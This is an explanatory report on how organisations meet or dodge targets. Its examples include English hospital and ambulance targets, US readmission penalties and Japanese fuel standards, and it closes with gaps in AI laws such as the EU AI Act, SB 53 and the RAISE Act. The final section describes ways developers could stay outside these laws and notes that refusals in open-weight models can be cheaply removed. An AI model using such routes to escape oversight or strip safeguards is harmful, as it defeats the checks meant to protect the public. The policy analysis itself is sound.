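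The timing weakens this evidence. In the researchers' calendar-year measure of age, people born in 1990 were 15 in 2005, the year before the law took effect, so the law had not yet kept any older pupils in school who could have influenced them. Only the groups born in 1991–93 could have met such pupils at that age. The estimated jump starts with the 1990 group, so part of it may have another cause. For example, some pupils may have behaved worse because they already knew they would have to stay in school longer. Still, violence among 15-year-olds generally rose most in the schools where it rose most among 16- and 17-year-olds, which suggests a common cause.

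Another possibility is that the same violence moved from the street into school. Beatton and colleagues reject this because police-recorded violence at ages 16 and 17 hardly changed. But their estimate is too imprecise to rule it out, because the 95% confidence interval includes a fall of about 2.5 offences per 1,000 people a year, the same as the estimated rise in violent suspensions. The police also miss many minor fights outside school, so their records would not show a fall in those. The results for 15-year-olds are better evidence of new violence, despite the problem with timing, because the law didn't change where those pupils had to be.

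A comparison of children by birth date also shows how much the police records miss. Queensland children born just before 1 January can start school a year earlier than those born just after it. The police records show no difference in violence between the two groups before age 18, but the school records show that the children who could start earlier were more violent at 16 and 17.

### Which pupils became more violent

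Beatton and colleagues think the main reason for the increase was a change in who stayed at school. Among pupils with a police record for violence by age 15, enrolment in grade 12 rose by 47%, compared with 12% among other pupils. The yearly risk of a violent suspension at 16 or 17 rose from about 5% to nearly 10% for pupils with such a record, and from about 1.6% to 1.8% for other pupils.

Pupils with a violent record made up less than 1% of the sample, so they can directly account for only about a sixth of the additional risk. The rest came from pupils without such a record, some of whom may have copied violent classmates or fought back against them. In classes with at least one pupil who had a violent record at 15, the risk of a violent suspension rose by 26%. In other classes it rose by about 5%, which could be due to chance. The researchers take this as evidence that the increase was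 limited to classes with violent pupils, but the difference between the two estimates could also be due to chance.

In schools where violence rose more, pupils were also more likely to commit crimes at ages 18 to 20 and less likely to finish with a certificate. The violence may have harmed them. These schools may also have had to keep more pupils who were already struggling, which could explain both the violence and the poor results later. We cannot tell from the correlation between schools which mattered more.

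### Whether the benefits exceeded the costs

The researchers valued the crime that the reform prevented by age 20 at $96.0 million and the additional schooling at $77.9 million, in 1993 US dollars. After they subtracted $1.1 million for changes in misconduct at school, the benefit was 1.22 times the cost. They valued the harm from each violent incident at school at about $2,000, the cost of an assault without injury. With everything else unchanged, each additional incident would have to cost about $30,000 to eliminate the net benefit. School violence therefore had little effect on whether the reform's benefits exceeded its costs, unless the researchers greatly underestimated the harm or frequency of that violence.

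A bigger weakness is that about a third of the benefits, $32.4 million, come from a fall in violent crime at ages 18 to 20 that could easily be due to chance. Without this amount, the benefit-cost ratio drops to about 0.8, and the reform costs more than it saves. The estimate also uses American figures for the cost of crime and schooling, which may not fit Queensland.

The calculation leaves out the effect of violence and disruption on classmates' learning, well-being and later earnings. It also leaves out some possible benefits, such as higher earnings for pupils who stayed longer and crimes prevented after age 20. The ratio of 1.22 is therefore a rough estimate, and the true value could be above or below 1.

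### Attendance and learning

A pupil can be enrolled without learning much. Pennig found that higher leaving ages did not change the share of enrolled American pupils who attended on an average day. So the pupils whom the laws kept in school do not seem to have stayed away in large numbers, though there may have been too few of them to change the average much. Later earnings are a better sign of whether the extra schooling was useful, but studies disagree about how leaving-age laws affected earnings.

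Britain raised its leaving age from 14 to 15 in 1947, which kept about half of the country's 14-year-olds in school for another year. Philip Oreopoulos studied this reform in 2006, along with laws in the United States and Canada, and estimated that an extra year of compulsory schooling raised earnings by roughly 10 to 15%. Paul Devereux and Robert Hart studied the British reform again in 2010 with better earnings data and found a gain of 4 to 7% for men and none for women. Both analyses cover the same schools at the same time, so classroom conditions cannot explain why their British estimates differ, and the quality of the earnings data is a more likely reason.

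In a 2008 paper, Jörn-Steffen Pischke and Till von Wachter found no wage gain when West German states lengthened compulsory schooling between 1948 and 1970. They suggest that pupils had already learned the basic skills employers value most, so an additional year taught them little that would raise their pay.

Beatton and colleagues suggest that such results may also arise because pupils who would rather have left disrupt everyone else's education. Researchers usually calculate the return to schooling by dividing the average change in earnings across a whole year group by the average additional time in school. This method assumes that the law affects earnings only through that additional time, so disruption would distort the result.

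Suppose a law makes 10 out of 100 pupils stay for another year, and each of the 10 later earns 10% more. If all 100 would otherwise earn the same, average earnings rise by 1% and average schooling by 0.1 years, which correctly gives a return of 10% per year. If disruption also lowers everyone's earnings by 0.5%, the average gain falls to 0.5%, and the same calculation gives a return of 5%. The 5% understates what the extra year was worth to those who stayed, but 0.5% is still the right figure for a government that wants to know the law's overall effect on earnings. The Queensland study does not measure earnings, so it cannot show whether disruption lowered them there, let alone in post-war Germany.

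The effect of a leaving-age law also depends on whether schools have room for the extra pupils. *Do Compulsory Schooling Laws Always Work?* (Nishijima and Pal, 2020) examines a 2009 amendment to Brazil's constitution that was to make schooling compulsory for 15- to 17-year-olds by 2016. About 53% of municipalities had adopted it by 2013. Nationally, it had no clear effect on the homicide rate for 15- to 19-year-olds. But in poorer municipalities that adopted it, classes grew, school performance worsened and crime increased. Municipalities chose when to adopt the amendment, so other changes at the same time may have contributed to these results, although the estimates were adjusted for lasting differences between municipalities.

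### How often crime moves elsewhere

In a 2009 review, Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers examined whether situational crime prevention moves crime elsewhere. Situational crime prevention means making a particular crime harder or riskier, for example with better locks or cameras. The 102 evaluations they reviewed contained 574 observations on whether crime had moved, such as to another place, time or type of offence. It had moved in 26% of the observations. In 27%, crime also fell beyond what the measure was meant to protect, which can happen when offenders don't know where the protection ends.

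In thirteen of the studies, Guerette and Bowers could compare how much crime moved to nearby areas with how much was prevented. When crime did move, the increase nearby tended to be smaller than the original reduction.

Laws that raise the school-leaving age may displace more crime than locks do, because a burglar stopped by a lock can go home, while a teenager who has to stay at school spends the day with hundreds of other pupils, some of whom may be violent. School violence probably did increase in Queensland and the United States, but the available estimates suggest that the increase offset only part of the fall in crime outside school. Researchers who first judged these laws by arrests and police records missed most of the increase, because schools dealt with so much of the violence themselves.

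## Meeting a target by reclassifying, delaying or leaving its scope

An organisation about to miss a target can relabel a case, change its timing, or move it to someone the rule does not cover. An ambulance service can log an urgent call in a category with no time limit. A hospital can wait months before adding a patient to the waiting list that officials check. A bank can sell a risky loan to an investment fund that doesn't have to follow banking rules. These responses don't have to involve false records, and some are harmless or even useful. To judge the target, researchers have to find out how many cases organisations handled in these ways and what happened to those cases afterwards.

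### The bunching test

When people respond to a sharp threshold, the data near it usually show the response. Suppose a hospital has to treat and discharge emergency patients, or admit them to a ward, within four hours. If staff ignored the limit, about as many patients would leave the emergency department in the last ten minutes before it as in the first ten minutes after it. The bunching test compares the number of cases just inside a threshold with the number that a smooth distribution predicts.

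The researcher counts patients in narrow bands of time, excludes the bands near the threshold and fits a smooth curve to the rest. The curve predicts how many patients the excluded bands would contain if there were no limit. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Minutes in the department | Predicted patients | Actual patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 211–220 | 100 | 105 | +5 |
| 221–230 | 95 | 115 | +20 |
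| 231–240 | 90 | 185 | +95 |
| 241–250 | 85 | 25 | −60 |
| 251–260 | 80 | 45 | −35 |
| 261–270 | 75 | 60 | −15 |
| 271–280 | 70 | 60 | −10 |

The bands up to 240 minutes contain 120 more patients than predicted and the later bands contain 120 fewer, so about 120 patients seem to have moved from the later bands to the earlier ones. If the spike were much larger than the gap, the curve would probably be wrong, or the extra patients would have come from outside these bands. A gap without a spike would suggest that patients had left the records, perhaps because the hospital sent them to a clinic that the limit did not cover.

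The test assumes that the limit does not affect the bands used to fit the curve. It could mislead if doctors made patients with simple injuries wait two hours instead of one so that they could hurry others out before the limit. It also doesn't show why the 120 patients were recorded as leaving before the limit. Doctors may have treated them faster, or a clerk may have typed in an earlier time. Researchers can apply the same test to limits on weight, income or company size, and in principle to AI laws that apply above a certain amount of computing power.

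### Ambulance times and waiting lists in England

In the early 2000s, the English health service gave each of its trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals and ambulances, a yearly rating of zero to three stars. A few key targets weighed heavily in the rating, and managers of badly rated trusts risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, compared the reported results with what inspectors and auditors found.

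Ambulance trusts had to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening calls within eight minutes. The target dated from 1996, but in 1999–2000 some trusts reached only 40%. It became a key target for the star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst trust reached nearly 70%.

Inspectors then found that about a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to less than eight minutes. In unaltered records, the number of responses falls fairly steadily from one minute to the next. The altered records had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly implies that staff had reclassified responses that took between eight and nine. The target didn't get ambulances to those patients any sooner. But altering these times can't easily explain the whole improvement. For a trust to rise from 40% to 70% this way alone, 30% of its ambulances would have to arrive between eight and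 nine minutes.

Trusts also had some freedom to decide which calls counted. The share of emergency calls they logged as immediately life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%, and the rules did not make clear when timing began. Some patients in urgent need got lower priority than less serious cases in the top category. Critics also alleged that some trusts had moved ambulance depots from the countryside to towns, where crews could reach more calls in time. If so, people in towns got help sooner and those in the countryside waited longer. Bevan and Hood give no figures on deaths or injuries for either group.

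A later review team revised the targets. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* reports that the new limit was seven minutes, measured to the arrival of the right vehicle, so the arrival of a crew that could not deal with the patient would no longer count. It also reports that patients not in immediate need, who had no target, sometimes waited several hours.

The worst documented harm occurred at a large hospital that met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. The hospital's incident records show that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and Bevan and Hood think the true number was probably higher. Nobody seems to have counted how many new patients kept their sight because a doctor saw them sooner, so the net effect is unknown.

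Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014) quotes a study by Marques and colleagues that measured the total wait for joint replacements, using English hospital records from 2006 to 2009. Official waits fell drastically, but the total time patients spent in hospital care before the operation did not. Patients with shorter official waits had spent longer in a "work-up" period before the hospital put them on the list. On this evidence, the target moved the waiting to a stage officials did not count.

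Some of the reported progress on waiting lists was real. In March 2003, almost nobody in England had officially waited more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission. The figure was 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings. Auditors who made spot checks at 41 English trusts in 2002 found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three and errors in at least one indicator at 19. But no one audited the figures systematically, and Bevan and Hood conclude that the real size of the improvement is unknown.

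### A spike at four hours and fewer deaths

The four-hour limit for emergency departments produced the sharpest disagreement. Besides the cancelled operations mentioned earlier, Bevan and Hood cite surveys in which doctors described hospitals bringing in extra staff for the weeks when officials measured performance. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of patients had left within four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had, up from 69% two years earlier. If patients remembered their waits accurately, the official figures were much too high, but waits had still become shorter.

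Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, studied all 155 English hospital trusts and found large improvements in waiting times between 2003 and 2006. They also looked for effort substitution (less effort on unmeasured work) and gaming (which they define as making measured performance look better than it is), and found no evidence of either.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as gaming. Bevan and Hood also include meeting a target in a way that misses its purpose, such as hiring extra staff for the measurement period. Kelman and Friedman's definition excludes such hiring, because patients really did wait less in those weeks. The kinds of evidence also differ. Inspectors and doctors can describe individual cases, such as a cancelled operation, that barely change a national average, but the average can show that such cases were not typical.

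Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used the bunching test on 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. By then, hospitals had to meet the four-hour limit for 95% of patients. A hospital that missed this target in any week paid about $300 for each patient who stayed past the limit, roughly twice the average payment for an emergency patient. The researchers found a very large spike in visits ending just before four hours.

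There is little sign that staff simply altered the records. In unaltered records, the last digit of the waiting times should be each number from 0 to 9 about equally often, and by this test less than 1% of the times looked wrong. In 2011–12, 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points. If altering times had been easy, these hospitals would presumably have altered a few more and avoided the fines. Admissions to wards and treatment costs also jumped just before four hours, which altering the recorded times could not have caused.

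The target shortened affected patients' stays by an average of 21 minutes. Those who would otherwise have stayed beyond four hours left 59 minutes sooner. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more people, raising the share of patients admitted by 4.6 percentage points. The additional admissions involved so little treatment that Gruber and colleagues call them "placeholders", which hospitals used to end the time counted toward the target. Government spending per patient over the next 30 days rose by about 5%.

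Deaths are harder to compare, because patients who stay longer in an emergency department tend to be sicker. In the invented example, 285 patients would have left between 211 and 240 minutes without any target, and 120 moved into that period because of it. Suppose 2% of the first group and 4% of the second would normally die within 30 days. Then about 10.5 of the 405 patients, or 2.6%, would be expected to die. If only 9 die, the target has prevented about 1.5 deaths, but the death rate is 2.2%, which is still higher than the 2% among patients who would have left in that period anyway. Someone who looked only at the raw figures would see deaths spike just before four hours and blame the target.

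With this kind of adjustment, Gruber and colleagues found that deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points among affected patients, or 14% in relative terms. After a year, the relative fall was about 3%. They estimate that the policy cost about $43,000 per year of life saved, even if patients gained no benefit after the first year.

A target can therefore cause obvious bunching and still save lives. The spike shows that hospitals responded to the limit, but whether patients benefit depends on how hospitals met it. Here, many patients got a treatment decision an hour sooner. The altered ambulance records had a similar spike, but nobody got help any faster.

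The drop in deaths seems to come from shorter waits rather than extra admissions. The target shortened waits most for patients with the most severe conditions, and their deaths fell most, but it raised their admissions no more than other patients'. On days when the wards were crowded, the target led to fewer extra admissions but prevented about as many deaths. Black (2022) argues against abolishing the target in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*, citing a study of two years of English data in which admitted patients who had waited much longer than four hours were more likely to die.

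The data cover no period before the target and no hospitals without it, so the estimate depends on the smooth curve. Gruber and colleagues also assume that doctors did not pick healthier patients to hurry. The patients who moved had been slightly less healthy than others with long waits, which would make the estimate of lives saved too low. New arrivals who were likely to stay more than three hours waited longer when several patients were close to four hours, but those likely to leave early did not.

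The study measured deaths among people who entered the emergency department. It would therefore miss harm to someone waiting at home because their ambulance was queuing outside the hospital, and it does not follow patients whose operations the hospital cancelled. Even so, it comes much closer to measuring total risk than waiting times do.

### Readmission penalties in the United States

Since October 2012, Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people, has cut payments to hospitals that have more readmissions within 30 days than it expects given their patients. The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, which became law in 2010, at first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia.

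The penalty can be much larger than the cost of the readmissions. An appendix to Gupta's *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* gives the formula, which multiplies the hospital's payments for a condition by the percentage by which readmissions exceed the expected number. If a hospital receives $1 million for 100 heart-failure patients, and 22 return when Medicare expected 20, readmissions are 10% too high and the penalty is $100,000. That is $50,000 for each extra readmission, five times the $10,000 Medicare pays for one stay. A cap limits the total penalty to 3% of the hospital's Medicare payments.

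Hospitals can lower their readmission figures by caring for patients better. They can also record more illnesses for each patient, which raises the number of readmissions Medicare expects. Medicare does not count returning patients if the hospital treats them in the emergency department without admitting them, or if they come back more than 30 days after discharge.

*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* (Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues, 2018) covers about nine million hospital stays between 2006 and 2014. Readmissions fell from 18.9% to 16.0% for heart attacks, from 23.0% to 21.4% for heart failure and from 17.4% to 16.5% for pneumonia. Adjusted for how ill patients were, the rates were almost flat until early 2010 and then began to fall quickly, well before the penalties started.

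Some of the adjusted fall came from changes in how hospitals recorded diagnoses. A University of Michigan study found that hospitals recorded more secondary diagnoses after the programme began, which made their patients look sicker (Medical Xpress, 2017). The researchers attributed nearly two-thirds of the adjusted fall to this. In a 2019 paper, Christopher Ody and colleagues put the share at about half and attributed it to a 2011 change in Medicare's electronic claim forms. The new forms allowed more diagnoses, so hospitals would have recorded more of them even without the penalties.

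Extra diagnoses cannot change the unadjusted rate, which counts only how many patients came back. For heart failure, Khera and colleagues' monthly estimates add up to an adjusted fall of about 3 percentage points, while the unadjusted rate fell by 1.6. For pneumonia, the falls were about 2 points and 0.9, and for heart attacks the two falls were nearly equal. For two of the three conditions, then, about half of the adjusted fall depends on patients having become sicker. Some may really have been sicker, since hospitals admitted fewer people for these conditions over the period.

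The dispute over deaths began with *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues, 2018), which studied about eight million hospital stays from 2005 to 2015. It found that deaths within 30 days of discharge rose faster after the programme began for heart failure and pneumonia, but not for heart attacks. NEJM Journal Watch gives the rise after the announcement as 0.22%. The additional deaths were mainly among patients who had not been readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals had turned away people who needed care. But when Wadhera and colleagues counted deaths within 45 days of admission, which includes deaths in hospital, they found no significant rise.

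Khera and colleagues found no significant change in the trend of deaths after discharge, either when the government announced the programme or when the penalties began. Deaths from heart failure had been rising since 2007. The two studies may not conflict on heart failure, because Khera and colleagues' 95% confidence interval includes an average rise of about 0.22 percentage points above the old trend between the announcement and the first penalties, which is as large as the rise in the other study. For pneumonia, their interval includes a rise of at most about 0.06 points by the end of those 30 months, so the studies do disagree.

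Some deaths also shifted from hospital to after discharge. Between 2006 and 2014, the death rate for pneumonia patients fell from 5.3% to 4.0% in hospital and rose from 7.6% to 8.6% in the month after discharge, while the combined rate stayed at about 13.2%. In a study that counts only deaths after discharge, this would look like a deterioration. For heart failure patients, the combined rate did rise, from 12.7% to 13.6%, but these figures are not adjusted for how ill the patients were.

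Gupta (2021) compared hospitals that faced stronger and weaker incentives, because trends over time can't separate the effect of the penalties from other changes in American medicine. He attributes two-thirds of the fall in readmissions to the penalties, along with a fall in deaths from heart attacks. About half of the hospitals' response was better care, and the rest was admitting fewer of the patients who returned. An earlier version of *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* linked the programme to a 5% fall in readmissions and a 3% fall in deaths within 30 days, but also reported suggestive evidence of harm to returning patients.

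Other researchers doubt that the penalties had much effect on readmissions. Ziedan and Kaestner (2021), in *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions*, argue that most earlier comparisons were unreliable. A hospital pays nothing up to its expected number of readmissions and steadily more beyond it, so if the penalty changes behaviour, the graph of later readmissions should bend at that point. Ziedan and Kaestner found little sign of a bend. This is good evidence about hospitals near the average, where penalties are small, but weaker evidence about those far above it. The method would also miss a response that all hospitals shared, such as a reaction to the publicity.

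Later comparisons had mixed results. *Association Between Financial Incentives in Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* found larger improvements from 2016 to 2019 at hospitals with larger initial penalties, but about a third of this was regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually bad results to improve on their own. *Association between Medicare's Hospital Readmission Reduction Program and readmission rates across hospitals* found that readmissions fell no faster at hospitals that depended more on Medicare patients. A study of another Medicare scheme, *Association between degree of exposure to the Hospital Value Based Purchasing Program*, found no sign that lower readmissions had led to more deaths.

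These studies suggest that the penalties reduced readmissions by less than the official figures implied, and that part of the reduction came from hospitals not admitting patients who returned. They do not establish that the programme increased deaths. Several counted deaths as well as readmissions, so they measured a large part of the total risk, but only for patients with the conditions they studied.

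### Heavier cars in Japan

Japanese fuel-economy rules set a lower standard for heavier cars. The standard falls in steps, so a car that gains a little weight may suddenly qualify for an easier one. Suppose cars under 1,400 kg must travel 16 km on a litre of fuel and heavier cars only 14 km. A car that weighs 1,390 kg and travels 15 km per litre fails. If the manufacturer adds 10 kg, the car passes, although it now burns slightly more fuel. (These numbers are invented.)

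In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (2018), Koichiro Ito and James Sallee applied the bunching test to the weight of Japanese cars. They found far more models just heavy enough to qualify for an easier standard than a smooth distribution would predict. When the government changed the weight thresholds, the clusters moved to the new ones, so ordinary engineering reasons can't explain them. Ito and Sallee estimate that manufacturers made about 10% of vehicles heavier in response to the rules, by an average of 110 kg. The added weight was real, whereas the low emissions of cars that ran cleanly only during tests were not present on the road.

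The extra weight increases fuel use, which the rules were meant to reduce. It also makes a car more dangerous to people in other vehicles, a harm that a fuel standard does not cover. Ito and Sallee roughly estimate the cost of the extra weight at $1 billion a year. An estimate of the policy's total effect would also have to include the fuel saved when manufacturers improved their engines.

A standard based on weight helps makers of large cars, who would find a single standard for all cars much harder to meet. Ito and Sallee find that letting manufacturers trade credits would spread the burden better, since a company that fell short could buy credits from one that did better than required. Under that system, manufacturers would gain nothing by adding weight. Replacing the steps with a smooth slope would remove the spikes, so the bunching test would no longer detect the distortion, even though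 manufacturers could still gain by making any car heavier.

### Loans leaving regulated banks

Capital rules require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, so that shareholders bear the first losses. This makes some loans expensive for a bank to keep, especially if it has little capital to spare. Investment funds and other lenders that these rules don't cover can buy those loans.

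Rustom Irani, Rajkamal Iyer, Ralf Meisenzahl and José-Luis Peydró studied this in *The Rise of Shadow Banking* (2021), using American supervisory records of large loans to companies, each funded by several lenders. They compared banks that had plenty of capital with banks that had little, within the same loan at the same time. Because the banks were lending to the same borrower, a change in the borrower's finances could not explain why one of them sold its share. They also used the fact that unexpected details in the American version of Basel III, the international capital rules agreed after the 2008 financial crisis, affected some banks more than others.

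Banks with less capital kept smaller shares of their loans, particularly of loans with higher capital requirements. Lenders not subject to those requirements took over the shares the banks gave up, which moved some of the risk outside bank supervision.

This could make the financial system safer. If a fund has long-term money from investors who can afford losses, a bad loan hurts those investors without endangering anyone's bank deposits. But some funds rely on money that investors can withdraw quickly. During the 2008 crisis, loans funded by such lenders were less likely to be renewed, and the prices of those loans swung more. A company that can't renew its loan may have to cut investment or jobs, even if no bank fails.

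Irani and colleagues measured the movement of loans and found signs of greater fragility where some of the loans went. This is evidence that *U* in the earlier formula, the risk outside the rules, rose in some places. They did not estimate how much safer the banks became, so the study does not establish whether the total risk *R* rose or fell.

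## What AI laws require to be tested and what they leave out

AI developers face almost no fixed targets like those set for English hospitals, which had to meet a four-hour limit, or Chicago schools, which had to bring a set share of their pupils up to a national norm. The laws in force by December 2026 require the largest companies to check their models for dangerous abilities, but the companies choose most of the tests and decide which results are acceptable. They therefore have less to gain from gaming a score than from keeping a model, or some period of its use, outside the rules.

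### What each rule requires

The European Union (EU) has the strongest duty to test. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures could affect large numbers of people across the EU. A model is in this group by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add others. Since August 2025, providers have had to evaluate these models, including with simulated attacks. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act does not list specific tests or set a pass mark.

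EU law requires every measure to be proportionate, so how much testing the Commission can demand is unsettled. Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, explain that a required evaluation is lawful only if it serves the law's aim, no less restrictive option would work equally well, and its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit. They warn that regulators have little guidance on applying these conditions to AI models and could ask for too little or too much.

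Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice for the European Commission in 2025, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show compliance in another way. Signatories write a safety framework and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before putting that model on the market. They must consider at least four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, loss of human control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

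California passed the first American law of this kind, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and counts those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year as large. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks, follow that framework, and summarise the results when it releases a model. SB 53 prescribes no tests, so a company has to run a particular test only if its own framework requires it.

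New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is now very similar to California's law, though early summaries describe a stricter version. According to Mondaq, the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 included a duty to test every model before release for an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces this duty with California's system of frameworks and reports. Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new state office can add reporting duties. Illinois has also enacted rules on safety frameworks and incident reports, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with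 New York's and California's.

President Trump issued an executive order on June 2, 2026. It sets up a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberattacks and a voluntary scheme for showing models to the government early, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order explicitly creates no mandatory licence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

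| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What triggers it | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Putting a model with systemic risk on the EU market | Evaluates the model and reduces the risks |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Signing the code | Follows a safety framework and reports on each model |
| SB 53 | Binding | Training above 10²⁶ operations, revenue above $500 million and, for the public report, release | Follows its own framework and summarises the results |
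| RAISE Act | Binding from January 1, 2027 | The same as SB 53, plus a filing before development | The same as under SB 53 |
| US executive order | Voluntary | The NSA's decision, based on a classified threshold | May offer early access for up to 30 days |

Critics doubt that the federal scheme is voluntary in practice. In *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, the commentator Zvi expects every company with a relevant model to take part, and cites the lawyer Jessica Tillipman's point that companies that want federal business will have to. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the scheme a "de facto" licensing system.

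Outsiders can't easily settle the matter. The White House finalised the scheme in August but had not published it a month later (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), and Conner found it still unpublished in mid-October. An NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026).

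Secrecy makes the federal tests harder to game, but the threshold for coverage is secret too. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted by Zvi, objects that most researchers at AI companies have no security clearance and so won't know whether the order covers the model they are training. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) says developers may also learn little about their results and have limited ways to challenge a designation.

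### Computing power and revenue

A developer can avoid SB 53 by training with slightly less than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so splitting a training run into stages does not lower it. The count excludes the computing power a model uses to answer questions, although a model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer.

Distillation, or training a small model on the output of a larger one, may be another way to avoid publishing a transparency report. Suppose a company trains a large model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and uses it to train a small one with 3 × 10²⁵. On a plain reading of SB 53, only the small model's own training counts towards its total, so it is not a frontier model even if it can do nearly as much as the large one. If the company releases only the small model, it might not have to publish a transparency report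 on either, though it would still need a framework for the large one.

New York's earlier version closed this gap by covering distilled models whose computing costs exceeded $5 million, but the final text omits that provision. The small model in the example would still exceed the EU's lower threshold.

Affiliates' revenue counts toward the limit, so a company can't get below it by moving its models into a subsidiary. But the limit is based on revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that earned $400 million in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028. Until then, its transparency reports would only have to give basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. It would have to report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but would not need a safety framework.

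No developer is publicly known to have kept a training run small, or distilled a model, to avoid these laws. Proving that motive would be difficult because small models are also cheaper to run. The bunching test described earlier would hardly help, since few companies train models near the threshold and they often keep secret how much computing power they use. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and consider whether outsiders can verify which companies the definitions cover.

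### Release and later changes

Under SB 53, a model is deployed when its developer makes it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company could give a model to hundreds of businesses as part of an "evaluation programme" and put off its transparency report. A court would have to decide whether evaluation was the main purpose. Even for an ordinary release, the report can appear on the same day as the model, after the company has decided to release it.

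A substantially modified model needs a new report, but the company's own framework describes how it decides which changes are substantial. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task 20% of the time, and each of ten updates adds 4 percentage points. It ends up succeeding 60% of the time, although no single update looked important. Giving the model new tools or more time to work could have a similar effect without changing the model itself. Software companies normally release frequent small updates, so an outsider would struggle to tell whether a company had split up a large change to avoid reporting it.

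Other people can also modify a model once its developer has published the weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Removing a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests usually takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power it has used or intends to use, so a small company that removes these refusals would probably have no duties under the law. The EU's 2025 guidelines treat a company as the provider of a modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the original computing power, so they also leave out most such changes.

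### Safety frameworks that companies write and revise

Under SB 53, a company breaks the law if it breaks the voluntary promises in its framework, so its lawyers have a reason to promise less. If the framework commits the company to testing by outside experts every two months, the company can violate it by missing one test. A breach of a promise to test "as appropriate" is much harder to prove.

The laws slightly limit how vague a framework can be. SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including how the company sets its danger thresholds and manages risks from internal use. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes New York's framework requirement as identical, but the New York text also requires the description to be "in detail".

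A large developer can revise its framework without anyone's approval. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change. It could drop a safety limit on June 1, release a model that breaks the old limit on June 10, and publish and explain the change on July 1. Claiming in the meantime to follow the old published version would be legally risky, because SB 53 bans materially false statements about compliance.

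Companies do weaken their frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). SB 53 had been in force for less than two months, but the timing does not show that the law caused the change. The reason stated in Semafor's headline is commercial, and Anthropic would have faced competitive pressure without any law.

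The American fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $500 million a year in revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, more than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Late amendments cut that maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York will fine companies up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the earlier version of its law. EU fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue. Bad publicity or a lost contract may worry a company more than any American fine, but only if someone notices the violation.

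### Dangers outside the list

SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover catastrophic risks, which they define as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve one of the following:

- a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a model that carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
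- a model that escapes the control of its developer or user

A thousand AI-assisted frauds costing $2 million each would do $2 billion of damage, but none would count as a catastrophic incident. A cyberattack might not count either if the attacker directs the model step by step, since that is arguably human oversight. The American lists omit large-scale manipulation of public opinion, which is one of the four dangers in the EU code. The federal order's benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities.

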